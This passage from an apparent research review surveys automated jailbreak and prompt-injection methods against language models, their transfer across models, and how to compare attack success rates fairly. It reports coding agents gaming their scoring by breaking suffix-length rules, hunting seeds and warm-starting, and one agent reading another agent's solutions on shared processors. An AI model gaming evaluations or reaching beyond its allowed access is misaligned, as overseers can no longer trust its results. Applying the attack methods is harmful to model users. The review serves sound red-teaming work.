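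FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing parts of its text, beat both older planners in both columns. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, it was one of the weaker tools and reached only 38% on OpenCodeInterpreter, well below the plain request. Testers therefore can't rely on how tools ranked against another target, which makes step 1 of RedEvoAgent's method especially valuable.

The ablations support this. On MiniMax in Claude Code, the same attacker agent succeeded on 77.5% of cases without a guide and 78.3% with one written by people. FlipAttack was one of its tools, and using it on every case would have given 91.8%. Removing the tool rankings from RedEvoAgent lowered its result from 93.2% to 76.9%, more than removing any other component did. The full RedEvoAgent beat FlipAttack by about four cases out of 280. Its lead was larger in Codex, where it reached 92.8% and FlipAttack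 81.1%.

Choosing a guide by its validation score can also select a worse one. On AgentHarm with MiniMax, the last revision raised the validation score from 18.5 to 28.1 but lowered the test score from 28.8 to 20.8. The validation set had only 20 cases, and the revised guide had shifted to repeating two tools instead of trying a wider range.

### Is it the planner or the pool?

A planner's success rate depends on both the attacks available to it and how well it chooses among them. Comparing the planner with random choice from the same pool can separate these two effects. *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for models that accept both text and images. Its pool has 30 strategies in six groups of five, covering the structure, meaning and encoding of the text and of the image. A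 language model picks one strategy from each group, which allows 15,625 combinations, and other models then produce the text and image.

On 50 requests about illegal activities, GPT-5 gave a harmful answer to 8% without any attack. Random combinations of attacks succeeded on 94%, averaging 3.24 queries, and the planner's combinations succeeded on 100%, averaging 1.90. The success rates differ by only three requests. If the planner made no difference, all three failures would land in the same group by chance about a quarter of the time.

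The saving in queries is more substantial, at about 41%, and helps explain why the success rates are so close. Each request allowed up to ten attempts. If a random combination had a one-in-three chance each time, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 98% of the time, so a planner could barely raise the success rate. With a limit of one or two queries, the planner might have had a clear lead.

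Zhao and colleagues argue that the planner's preferences match what works, because the strategies it chose more often had higher success rates. The match is loose, since the planner used metaphor 421 times in text, with 43% success, but restricted the output format only 262 times, with 69% success. It never picked some strategies, so its results don't show how well the target resists them. Random choice would have used those strategies regularly, and it still reached 94% success.

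Similar comparisons for the other planners show larger effects:

| Attack and target | What replaced the learned choice | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAJIC, GPT-4o | Random choice | 65.2% | 95.7% |
| Multimodal planner, GPT-5 | Random choice | 94% | 100% |
| RedCodeAgent, OpenCodeInterpreter | Same agent without its memory | 61.2% | 70.3% |
| RedEvoAgent, MiniMax-M2.5 | Same agent without its guide | 77.5% | 93.2% |

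Choosing the right combination seems to matter most when the attacks differ widely in strength and the attacker has few attempts. When most combinations work, a planner mainly reduces the number of queries the attacker needs.

### Agents that write new attack algorithms

All of these planners choose from techniques that people have supplied or published. The coding agents in *Claudini* (March 2026) go further by rewriting the search algorithm itself. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code with access to 33 published attack algorithms and their results. In each cycle, it read the results so far, wrote a new algorithm and tested it with a fixed amount of computation. It aimed to lower the same kind of loss that GCG uses.

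The first target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe under a given policy. An attack succeeded if a suffix made it label a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its algorithms on one request, and the *Claudini* team tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| Algorithm | Loss on the development request | Loss on test requests | ASR |
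|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Best from the agent's first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Best from the agent's second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The published algorithms reached a lower loss on the development request but did much worse on the test requests. The agent's two runs were independent and produced quite different algorithms, so the improvement probably wasn't a single lucky find. The gap between 48% and 80% is 13 of the 40 requests.

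In the second experiment, the agent had to make three small models produce random token sequences. These sequences have no meaning to exploit, so progress had to come from better optimization. The team then used the resulting algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best published method succeeded on 82%.

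Optuna, a standard program for automatic tuning, had already tuned the settings of that published method. It ran 100 trials for each of 25 methods. On the random sequences, the agent beat the best of these tuned methods by its sixth experiment and eventually reached a loss about ten times lower. Better settings alone therefore can't explain the agent's success.

The advantage wasn't the same on every model. This table compares the agent's best-known algorithm, v82, with whichever published method did best on each model, tuned or untuned. The figures are losses on new random sequences, so lower is better:

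| Model | Best published method | Agent's v82 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.01 | 0.77 |

A tester who replaced all the published methods with v82 would have a weaker attack on two of these models, although the comparison favors the older methods by picking the best one separately for each model. On Llama-2-7B, v82 did worse than even ordinary GCG, which had a loss of 4.15, although the agent had used that model during development. Adding v82 to an ensemble would be safer than relying on it alone.

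### Mostly recombination

*Claudini* traces most of the agent's progress to merging published methods and tuning the result. The best algorithm from the first run against the safeguard model combined MAC, which smooths the gradient over several steps, with TAO's way of scoring replacement tokens. The second run started from a version of GCG that changes several tokens at once and added a way to escape local optima. When the search stalls, the algorithm changes a few tokens at random, searches briefly from there and keeps the result if it is better.

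Such escape mechanisms were the main source of new ideas. They address the problem in the earlier two-token example, where a search that accepts only improvements gets stuck at AA. Even these ideas were new only to these attacks, since iterated local search is a well-known optimization technique.

Combining more techniques didn't always help. The agent's first algorithm for random sequences combined techniques from several methods and had a loss of 5.24. The agent abandoned it and merged two techniques instead, which reached a loss of 0.54 after tuning. Another variant had a loss of 9.11, worse than ordinary GCG, but merging one of its features with the two-part hybrid led to v82, which had a loss of 0.12. Testing that variant alone would not have suggested that it could be useful.

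The agents depended heavily on the library of published algorithms. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the library. These losses appear to be averages per token. If so, the attacked model gave each desired token a typical probability of about 12% without the library and 89% with it. For GPT-5.5, the best loss was 6.03 without the library and 1.06 with it.

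Even this test didn't show what the agents could invent on their own, because they still had internet access. Opus 4.6 found a published method online and downloaded a small model to use with it. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

The choice of agent also mattered. Kimi K2.6 roughly matched Opus 4.6 and arrived at the same main idea, while GLM-5.1 did worse than Optuna. The team treats its results as a lower bound, so newer agents may do better. It also suspects the setup held the agents back, because they had to run a complete attack to test any idea, whereas a human researcher could test part of one.

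### Gaming the score

After about 95 versions in the first run against the safeguard model, Claude stopped finding real improvements and began to exploit the scoring. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds, and started each run from the best suffix of the previous one. These changes greatly lowered the loss on the development request but didn't work on the test requests.

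The warm starts improved the score because the computation limit didn't count the work needed to produce the starting suffix. The algorithm itself didn't improve, and the suffix became increasingly specialized to one request.

GPT-5.5 found a different shortcut for the random sequences. It placed the desired sequence in the starting input, which gave a loss of 0.04 on new sequences, the lowest of any agent. Testing on held-out random sequences couldn't expose this shortcut, because it worked on all of them. Only changing the task exposed it, when it did worse against Meta-SecAlign than the best method tuned by Optuna.

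In another run, GPT-5.5 found a Claude agent running on the same processors, looked at that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. Anyone using agents to test a defense needs to prevent them from accessing the test cases, count all the computation behind an attack and check what the winning algorithm actually does.

### Should every defense have to survive this?

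*Claudini* argues that new defenses should at least survive attacks developed by AI agents, and that claims of robustness aren't credible for a defense that fails. The argument is persuasive because many evaluations skip tailoring attacks to the defense, which takes expert time, and an agent can do some of this work automatically. The large gains from tuning published methods also suggest that tests with default settings underestimate attackers.

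The evidence for this general rule is still limited. An agent adapted its attack to the defense only in the gpt-oss-safeguard-20b experiment. The algorithms that broke Meta-SecAlign came from work on unrelated models, so they are strong general attacks rather than tailored ones. The injection task was also simple, since the attacker only had to make the model output one fixed word. Getting an agent to leak data or send an email could be harder.

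These algorithms also need the target's weights and gradients. A company can run them on its own models, but outside testers can't run them directly on a closed one. The algorithms also search only for suffixes, and a defense could survive every suffix and still fail against a different kind of prompt, as R2D2 did. In principle, agents could also develop attacks that write ordinary prose, but a judge would have to score the target's replies for harm, in place of a simple loss, and the agents could exploit that judge.

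Breaking a particular published defense is also a different skill from improving a general algorithm. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, tests whether agents can break 75 defenses for image classifiers. According to *Claudini*, the best agents broke 75% of the defenses written as security exercises but only 21% of those from real research. Today's agents may do much better, but the gap suggests that an agent's failure to break a defense doesn't prove the defense is strong. A developer could first check whether the agent can break a few similar defenses that people have already broken.

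## Do attacks developed on one model work on another?

An attacker who can't run a full search on a model can develop the attack on another one and carry something over. Four different things can transfer:

| What carries over | Example | What it needs from the new target |
|---|---|---|
| A finished attack string | A GCG suffix | Nothing before the attempt |
| A learned generator | AmpleGCG | Nothing, though more attempts help |
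| A policy for choosing attacks | MAJIC's table, filled in on a stand-in model | A few queries, to try several attacks |
| An attack algorithm, run afresh | GCG, or v82 from *Claudini* | Gradients, token probabilities or many queries |

A finished string is the answer to a question about one model, and the same question can have a different answer on the next. Suppose the two-token search from earlier now has a second target:

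| Suffix | Loss on the first model | Loss on the second model |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 3 |
| AB | 4 | 1 |
| BA | 4 | 5 |
| BB | 1 | 6 |

BB is the best suffix on the first model and the worst on the second. A new search on the second model finds AB in one swap, even if it starts from BB. The search algorithm transfers because it uses measurements from the new target, while a copied string, a generator or a policy relies on what worked on other models. An algorithm can still be weaker on some models than on others, as v82 was on Llama-2-7B.

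*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) presents AutoInject, a prompt injection method that uses reinforcement learning to train a new small attacker model for each test case, with up to 260 queries. The attacker writes suffixes, and a second model compares each new one with the best so far, so the attacker can learn even when both fail. AutoInject succeeded 22% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, while ready-made templates never succeeded.

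### Models that represent text alike

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a way to predict when finished prompts would transfer. They applied 33 known jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model gave ten replies to each prompt, and a judge scored every reply from 0 to 1. They measured a prompt's strength by its average score on the source model, and counted the prompt as successful on the target model if at least one reply there scored 0.5 or higher.

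They measured similarity on harmless text, so that refusals wouldn't affect it. For each of 10,000 ordinary prompts, they found the 100 other prompts whose activations were closest to it in a given model. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of neighbor pairs in models A and B, then

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

Two models that agree on 50 of the 100 neighbors for every prompt have a similarity of 50/150, or 0.33.

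For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then calculated how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). They used AUROC, which is the chance that a prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than one that fails. AUROC was never low for very similar models, but it was also high for some dissimilar ones. Similarity and AUROC were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, although only six models were that large, and three of those were versions of Llama 70B.

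AUROC measures how well the prompts are ranked, not how often they succeed. A target model that resists 99% of the prompts can still have a high AUROC if the few that succeed were the strongest on the source model. Similar models also tend to share a developer and training data, which could explain both the similarity and the shared weaknesses.

An experiment with distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, partly addresses this objection. Angell and colleagues trained student models on the replies that a teacher model from a different family gave to 52,000 harmless prompts. They also included each student's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safety training. When Qwen-2.5 14B imitated Gemma-2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they shared about 59 of every 100 neighbors, up from 44. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks that were strong on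 the student, including GCG suffixes optimized on it, worked better on the teacher after distillation.

An attacker could therefore build a better stand-in for a closed model without sending that model any harmful requests. The experiment is weaker evidence that shared representations cause the transfer, because imitation also changes the student model's style and habits.

### Universal suffixes

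A suffix can be universal, meaning it works for many requests, without transferring to other models. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* studies this kind of universality. It tested 1,200 GCG suffixes, each optimized on Gemma-2-2B for a single request, with 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

The study measured how far each suffix took over the model's attention at the last position before the reply. Let $y$ be the total output of the attention mechanism there, and $y_{\text{suffix}}$ the part that comes from the suffix:

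$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{y_{\text{suffix}} \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

These scores sum to 1 across all tokens in the prompt. At layer 20, a suffix's score had a moderate rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests on which it worked.

Two interventions suggest the link is causal. Rewarding GCG for capturing attention raised the average share of requests a suffix worked on from 11% to 21% on Gemma and from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B. Shrinking the strongest 1% of attention contributions to a tenth of their size cut GCG's success rate from 60% to 9% on Gemma and to 24% on Llama.

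A suffix captures attention through a particular model's weights and the formatting tokens at the end of its prompts. Another model may differ in both, so a suffix that works for most requests on one model could work for none on another.

### Models fine-tuned from a public base

Many companies build products by fine-tuning an open model, so an attacker may have the weights of the target's direct ancestor. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, fine-tuned each of eight open chat models on five ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and coding. They compared GCG strings made on the original model with GCG run directly on the fine-tuned versions, using 100 AdvBench requests. The last column shows their own attack, Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), which never queries the target:

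| Original model | GCG string from the original | GCG run on the fine-tuned model | PGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.4% | 47.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 9.4% | 29.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 34.8% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 17.2% | 43.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 17.8% | 48.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.0% | 59.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 24.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 39.6% | 70.2% | 85.6% |

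Even between models this closely related, copied strings succeeded only a third to a little over half as often as strings from a fresh GCG search. Optimizing on two models at once helped in one case. Strings optimized on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna together had a 40.2% success rate on fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, but between 0.6% and 21.8% on fine-tuned versions of the other seven models.

PGP searches for strings that are likely to transfer. The attacker fine-tunes four stand-ins from the same original and records which jailbreaks work on them. For each stand-in, a linear classifier then learns a direction $u_m$ in the original's activations that separates the jailbreaks that transfer from those that don't. If $h$ and $h'$ are the activations without and with a suffix, the search maximizes

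$$(h'-h)\cdot u_{\text{jailbreak}} + \frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}(h'-h)\cdot u_m$$

averaged over several layers. The first term keeps the attack working on the original model, and the second favors transfer.

The classifiers' predictions for Llama-2-7B were about 75% accurate, but always predicting failure would be equally accurate if only a quarter of the jailbreaks transferred, as in the table's GCG result for that model. The attack results are better evidence. With the same kind of gradient search as GCG, PGP's scoring raised success on the five Llama-2-7B versions from 21–27% to 52–65%.

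PGP beat direct GCG on all eight families without access to the targets, so the middle column understates how vulnerable those models are. AutoDAN, run directly on the fine-tuned models, beat PGP on four families and reached 100% on the DeepSeek family.

Tan and colleagues also propose a defense in which the company, before fine-tuning, secretly reorders and rescales the original model's internal parameters without changing its outputs. This cut PGP's success from 67–89% to 18–31% on four model families. The size of the drop is surprising because any string that works on the original also works on the rearranged copy. The protection must come from how the rearrangement changes the later fine-tuning, and other teams need to test the defense.

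### A broader suffix search

A search can also produce more transferable strings without any information about the target's ancestry. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) divided GCG's usual 500 steps among several searches. They ran ten searches of 30 steps each, then continued the four most promising suffixes for another 50 steps each. They chose the four using both the average loss and the loss on the hardest half of the training requests, because further progress on easy requests can lower the average without making the attack succeed on any new ones.

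With Llama-2-7B as the source model, this raised average success on seven other models from 52.5% to 69.7% for GCG and from 52.7% to 69.3% for I-GCG. Choosing the final suffix by the new criteria mattered more than using them to decide which searches to continue.

High transfer rates may be due more to a weak target than to a good attack. Suffixes from ordinary GCG worked more often on the seven targets than on Llama-2 itself, where their success rate was only 43.7%. The test prompts also included instructions for how to begin the reply, which probably helped the attacks succeed.

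The direction of transfer mattered a great deal. With the broader search, suffixes developed on Llama-2 broke Yi-1.5-9B 82% of the time, while suffixes developed on Yi broke Llama-2 only 17% of the time. The broader search raised the success rate of Llama-2 suffixes on Gemma-7B only from 5.8% to 7.2%. The Yi figures warrant some caution because the published table still labels its margins of error as placeholders.

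### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

A trained attacker can write a new prompt for each request, so it doesn't depend on one string surviving the move. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter attacker against deliberately weakened copies of a target and then tested it on eight models:

| Target | ASR |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.5% |
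| GPT-3.5 | 76.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 36.0% |

Weakening a target this way requires fine-tuning it on harmful answers, so the attacker had presumably never trained against the four closed models. Extra training against Llama-2 raised the attacker's success on Llama-2 by 3.8% but lowered it on Llama-3 by 4.3%. Some of what the attacker learns evidently doesn't transfer, even between two generations of the same model family.

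Those targets are old, and newer models pose a harder problem. Reinforcement learning of this kind generates a group of $K$ attacks for each case and learns from the differences in their results. If each attack succeeds with probability $s$, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

If each attack independently succeeds with probability $s$, the chance that at least one attack in a group of eight succeeds is 57% when $s$ is 10%, but only 0.8% when $s$ is 0.1%. If every attack in a group fails, the attacker learns nothing from that group.

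Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, met this problem with prompt injection against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. They used AgentDyn, a set of 560 test cases in which an agent shops, uses GitHub or handles daily tasks. Training a small attacker directly against GPT-5.6-Luna or the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra produced no successes at all. They therefore trained one attacker against a series of increasingly robust models, so that each stage gave the next a warm start. These are the shares of cases that at least one of ten attempts broke:

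| Training sequence | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Final target only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 87.5% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | – | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

The attacker started with GPT-4o-mini, which was apparently so easy to attack that the attacker learned almost nothing useful against Luna. Yin and colleagues recommend testing the attacker on candidate models before each stage and choosing the most robust one it can already break occasionally.

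The final attacker also worked on six models it had never trained against, including GPT-6-Luna, where it succeeded in 47.3% of cases. On another of the six, Muse-Spark-1.2, its success rate rose from 35.5% to 82.3% after further training. These are the strongest results here for a learned generator, both when used as is and as a starting point for further training.

### Stronger targets and deployed products

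Prompts found on weaker models tend to do worse on stronger ones. For *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues collected prompts that worked on each of five open models and tried them on the other four. Prompts from Llama-3-8B worked 81% to 87% of the time on the other models. Prompts from two Mistral models and a Qwen2.5 model worked on Llama-3-8B only 61% to 63% of the time, though those from Qwen3-32B reached 89%.

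In their main test, Hu and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 prompts for each of 200 HarmBench behaviors. They screened the prompts on two small Llama models and sent the best 30 per behavior to closed models. At least one prompt worked for 99.5% of behaviors on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Individual prompts may have transferred much less reliably, because if each of 30 independent prompts had a 10% chance of working, at least one would still work for 96% of behaviors.

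The same approach succeeded on only 14% of behaviors on GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 23% with low reasoning and none with medium reasoning. At medium, OpenAI's service rejected most of the prompts with an error before the model produced any output. Hu and colleagues suspect that a separate filter blocked them. If so, the zero is weak evidence of how well the model itself resists the attack.

Products can also obscure a model's own robustness. Chen and colleagues reached Claude 3.5 Sonnet through a service that added Amazon's guardrails, which probably contributed to AutoInject's low success rate of 12.6%. Inside Claude Code, suffixes that RedEvoAgent's GCG tool had optimized on a small Qwen model did worse than the request alone. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded on AgentDyn, which suggests that transferred attacks can work on agents, although a benchmark lacks some of a commercial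 product's defenses.

### What a tester can conclude

Suppose a tester sends a target the attack strings that worked on last year's models, and they elicit 30 of the 100 behaviors tested. Barring errors by the judge, the target is vulnerable on at least those 30, and the test took only a few queries per behavior. If the strings elicit none, the lower bound on the number of vulnerable behaviors is still zero, as it was before the test.

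An attack's failure on a second model is weak evidence that the model is robust, because the attack can fail for other reasons. The string may have been too specific to the model it was developed on, a filter may have blocked it, or the tester may have been unlucky. Angell and colleagues found that nearly one in five of their prompts received both the lowest and the highest possible score across ten replies from the same model. A tester who samples one reply will miss many of those successes.

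Even a new training run can give a misleading result if its first stage uses an unsuitable model. For example, a tester who had tried only GPT-4o-mini for that stage might have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.6-Luna was safe.

Transferred attacks are therefore most useful at the start of a test. The tester can sample several replies to each one, then use the remaining budget to search for new attacks on the behaviors that none of them elicited. Some of these searches can start from the transferred attacks that came closest to working, and others from neutral strings.

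## What makes a comparison of single and combined attacks fair?

A combination of attacks usually makes more attempts than any of its members, and extra attempts raise the success rate even if combining the attacks achieves nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that works on 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts and a 98% chance within 80. Suppose a tester gives four attacks 20 attempts each. The best of them breaks 64% of the behaviors, and all four together break 90%. The best attack would have broken 98% by itself with all 80 attempts, so the 26-point difference doesn't show that combining attacks helps.

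A fair comparison tests a combined attack against the best single attack with the same total budget. The tester has to choose that single attack by its results at the full budget, since the best attack with 20 attempts may not be the best with 80. Published comparisons often lack this control. The TASO paper, for example, compares its method with attacks that had different budgets.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) describes an extreme case. An attack called Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how a model samples its replies. Its developers reported 89% success on Llama-2-13B, compared with 31% for GCG, but they sampled 392 replies per request for their own attack and only one for GCG. If a single reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies will include at least one that is harmful 98% of the time.

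When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, most settings made little difference to how often a single reply was harmful, which was about 20% of the time. Sampling 49 replies per setting raised the success rate, especially at high temperatures, which make replies more varied. They also sent Llama-2-7B a set of plain requests 50 times each, without any jailbreak, and got a harmful reply to 83% of them. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on that model. Many of the plain requests were fairly innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so the 83% is weak evidence of how dangerous the model was. Still, the result suggests that a sophisticated attack may add very little to plain repetition.

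### Best-of-N, and why attempts aren't independent

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) introduced an attack that relies on repetition. Software makes small random changes to a request, such as swapping letters or changing capitalization, and sends new versions until one works. Later evaluations have allowed it up to 10,000 attempts per request. When its developers sent the successful text prompts again, only about 30% of the replies were harmful, so much of the attack's success evidently comes from luck rather than from finding prompts that work reliably.

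The formula above would overestimate how quickly such an attack improves, because some behaviors are much easier to obtain than others. In each of these hypothetical cases, the average success rate for one attempt is 5%:

| Chance of success per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every behavior | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 9% on half of them, 1% on the rest | 5% | 52% | 82% |
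| 50% on a tenth of them, 0% on the rest | 5% | 10% | 10% |

A tester who knows only the average can't tell these cases apart. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore estimate how the chance of success varies across behaviors. They assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From $n$ attempts per behavior, they predict the success rate after a larger number, $N$:

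$$\text{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - \bigl(1-\text{ASR}(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The fitted $\alpha$ is larger when few behaviors have a chance of success close to zero, and a larger $\alpha$ means the share of behaviors broken rises faster with more attempts. If an attack breaks 60% of behaviors in 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, it should break about 84% in 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested such predictions on 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. Their predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per behavior, were off by 1.7 points on average. A simpler method was off by 12 points because it treats any behavior that survives the first 100 attempts as unbreakable. Predictions far beyond the measured range are still risky. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates don't follow the clean power-law curve that the formula assumes.

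Attempts also have to differ from one another. A fixed prompt sent 100 times to a target that always gives the same reply amounts to one attempt, as *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out. If the attempts do differ, a tester who has stored $M$ of them can calculate the success rate for any smaller budget without sending more queries. When $s$ of the stored attempts succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $N$ includes at least one success is

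$$1 - \binom{M-s}{N}\bigg/\binom{M}{N}$$

If 5 of 100 stored attempts succeeded, a random 20 of them would include at least one success 68% of the time. Sampling from stored attempts in this way makes it easy to compare Best-of-N with other attacks at equal budgets. It doesn't suit PAIR, where each draft depends on the replies to earlier ones, so a random selection isn't what an attacker with a smaller budget would have sent.

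### Rankings at equal budgets

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 black-box attacks under the same limit on calls to the target. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N after five calls (60.5% to 43.5%), but Best-of-N led after 100 (96.0% to 91.5%). Which attack is stronger depends on the budget, so a combination could beat one of them at a small budget and lose to it at a large one.

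They then built a joint attack, ReCode, from three parts. An attacker model rewrites the request in milder language, software makes random character changes like those in Best-of-N, and a template presents the result as a coding task. They compared it with versions that lacked one part and with earlier attacks, including ReNeLLM, which also rewrites requests and embeds them in scenarios. These are the success rates on 100 requests with at most 20 calls each:

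| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average of five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% | 39.2% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% | 57.0% |
| ReCode without rewriting | 5% | 12% | 4% | 27.2% |
| ReCode without the coding task | 49% | 70% | 57% | 65.0% |
| ReCode without random changes | 63% | 77% | 38% | 73.6% |
| Complete ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% | 81.0% |

This is some of the better evidence that a joint attack can beat its parts, because the version without the coding task and the version without the random changes also had 20 calls each. The version without rewriting had only five fixed templates, so its low score partly reflects fewer attempts. The coding task made the attack worse on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the average alone doesn't show. ReCode's lead may shrink with a larger budget, as TAP's lead over Best-of-N did.

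### Judge errors accumulate too

A judge also produces more false successes as the number of attempts grows, as in the 727-prompt ensemble that Beyer and colleagues ran. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless replies as successes and its errors are independent, an attack with 50 attempts gets at least one false success 64% of the time, and four such attacks together get one 98% of the time. Giving the best single attack all 200 attempts corrects for this only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on the single attack and the combination.

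It often doesn't. If $a$ is the true success rate for single attempts, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly flags, the measured rate will on average be

$$ta + f(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge's mistakes make two equally vulnerable targets look different. An attack breaks each target exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The same thing can happen with two attacks on one target, for instance if one produces garbled replies that the judge mistakes for harmful ones.

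In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and they agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful.

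That correction is rough, because an attack may produce several flagged replies for one behavior. If each reply independently had a 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of five was harmful would be 71%. The researchers sensibly recommend that testers collect several flagged replies for each behavior instead of stopping at the first.

They also found that four other judges did little better than chance on these replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) got much better results from six automatic evaluators on two sets of human-labeled replies. The best evaluator was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then scores the reply against a rubric, came second with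 89.5% and 93.0%.

The difference between the two studies comes partly from the replies they used. The first included only replies that had already fooled or convinced one judge, which left out most of the easy refusals. Mu's two sets were small, with 400 and 330 replies, and the team that developed JADES had created one of them.

Even good evaluators aren't accurate enough for long searches. JADES counted 5.8% of the failed attacks in one set as successes, and 3.9% in the other. If errors are independent, a 3.9% rate would produce at least one false success in 50 failed attempts 86% of the time. High overall accuracy can also hide many false successes. Mu found that JailbreakBench's evaluator agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but more than a third of the successes it reported in that set were false.

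### Requiring the same verdict ten times

Some judges also give different verdicts on the same reply. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave a verdict of "harmful" ten times in a row. They tested Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, on five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict, and PAIR's fell from 96% to 80%.

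The drop disappeared when Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, which makes its verdicts nearly deterministic. They conclude that the judge's randomness caused the entire drop. If so, the drop doesn't show that the attacks work unreliably. Better evidence of unreliable attacks is the 30% success rate when Best-of-N's prompts were resent.

A judge set to a temperature of zero is consistent, but it can repeat the same mistake every time. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten can reject many real successes. If a judge recognizes a harmful reply 95% of the time, that reply will pass all ten checks only about 60% of the time. A majority vote would lose far fewer real successes, and people could check a sample of the replies for mistakes the judge makes consistently. Tests of layered safeguards need the same precautions.

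Whether an attack must work repeatedly also depends on the harm. Someone who wants dangerous instructions needs only one good answer and can ignore the failures. An attacker using prompt injection may get only one attempt, so the success rate for a single attempt is more relevant.

### What to count as the budget

He and colleagues limit calls to the target because every black-box attack makes them and a tester can count them directly. These calls cost the attacker money, and a provider may also notice repeated harmful requests and suspend the account. But counting target calls leaves out work done outside the target. In their tests of five targets, ReNeLLM averaged 3.9 target calls per request with a limit of 100, but it could call its attacker model many times before each target call. He and colleagues therefore report attacker calls separately.

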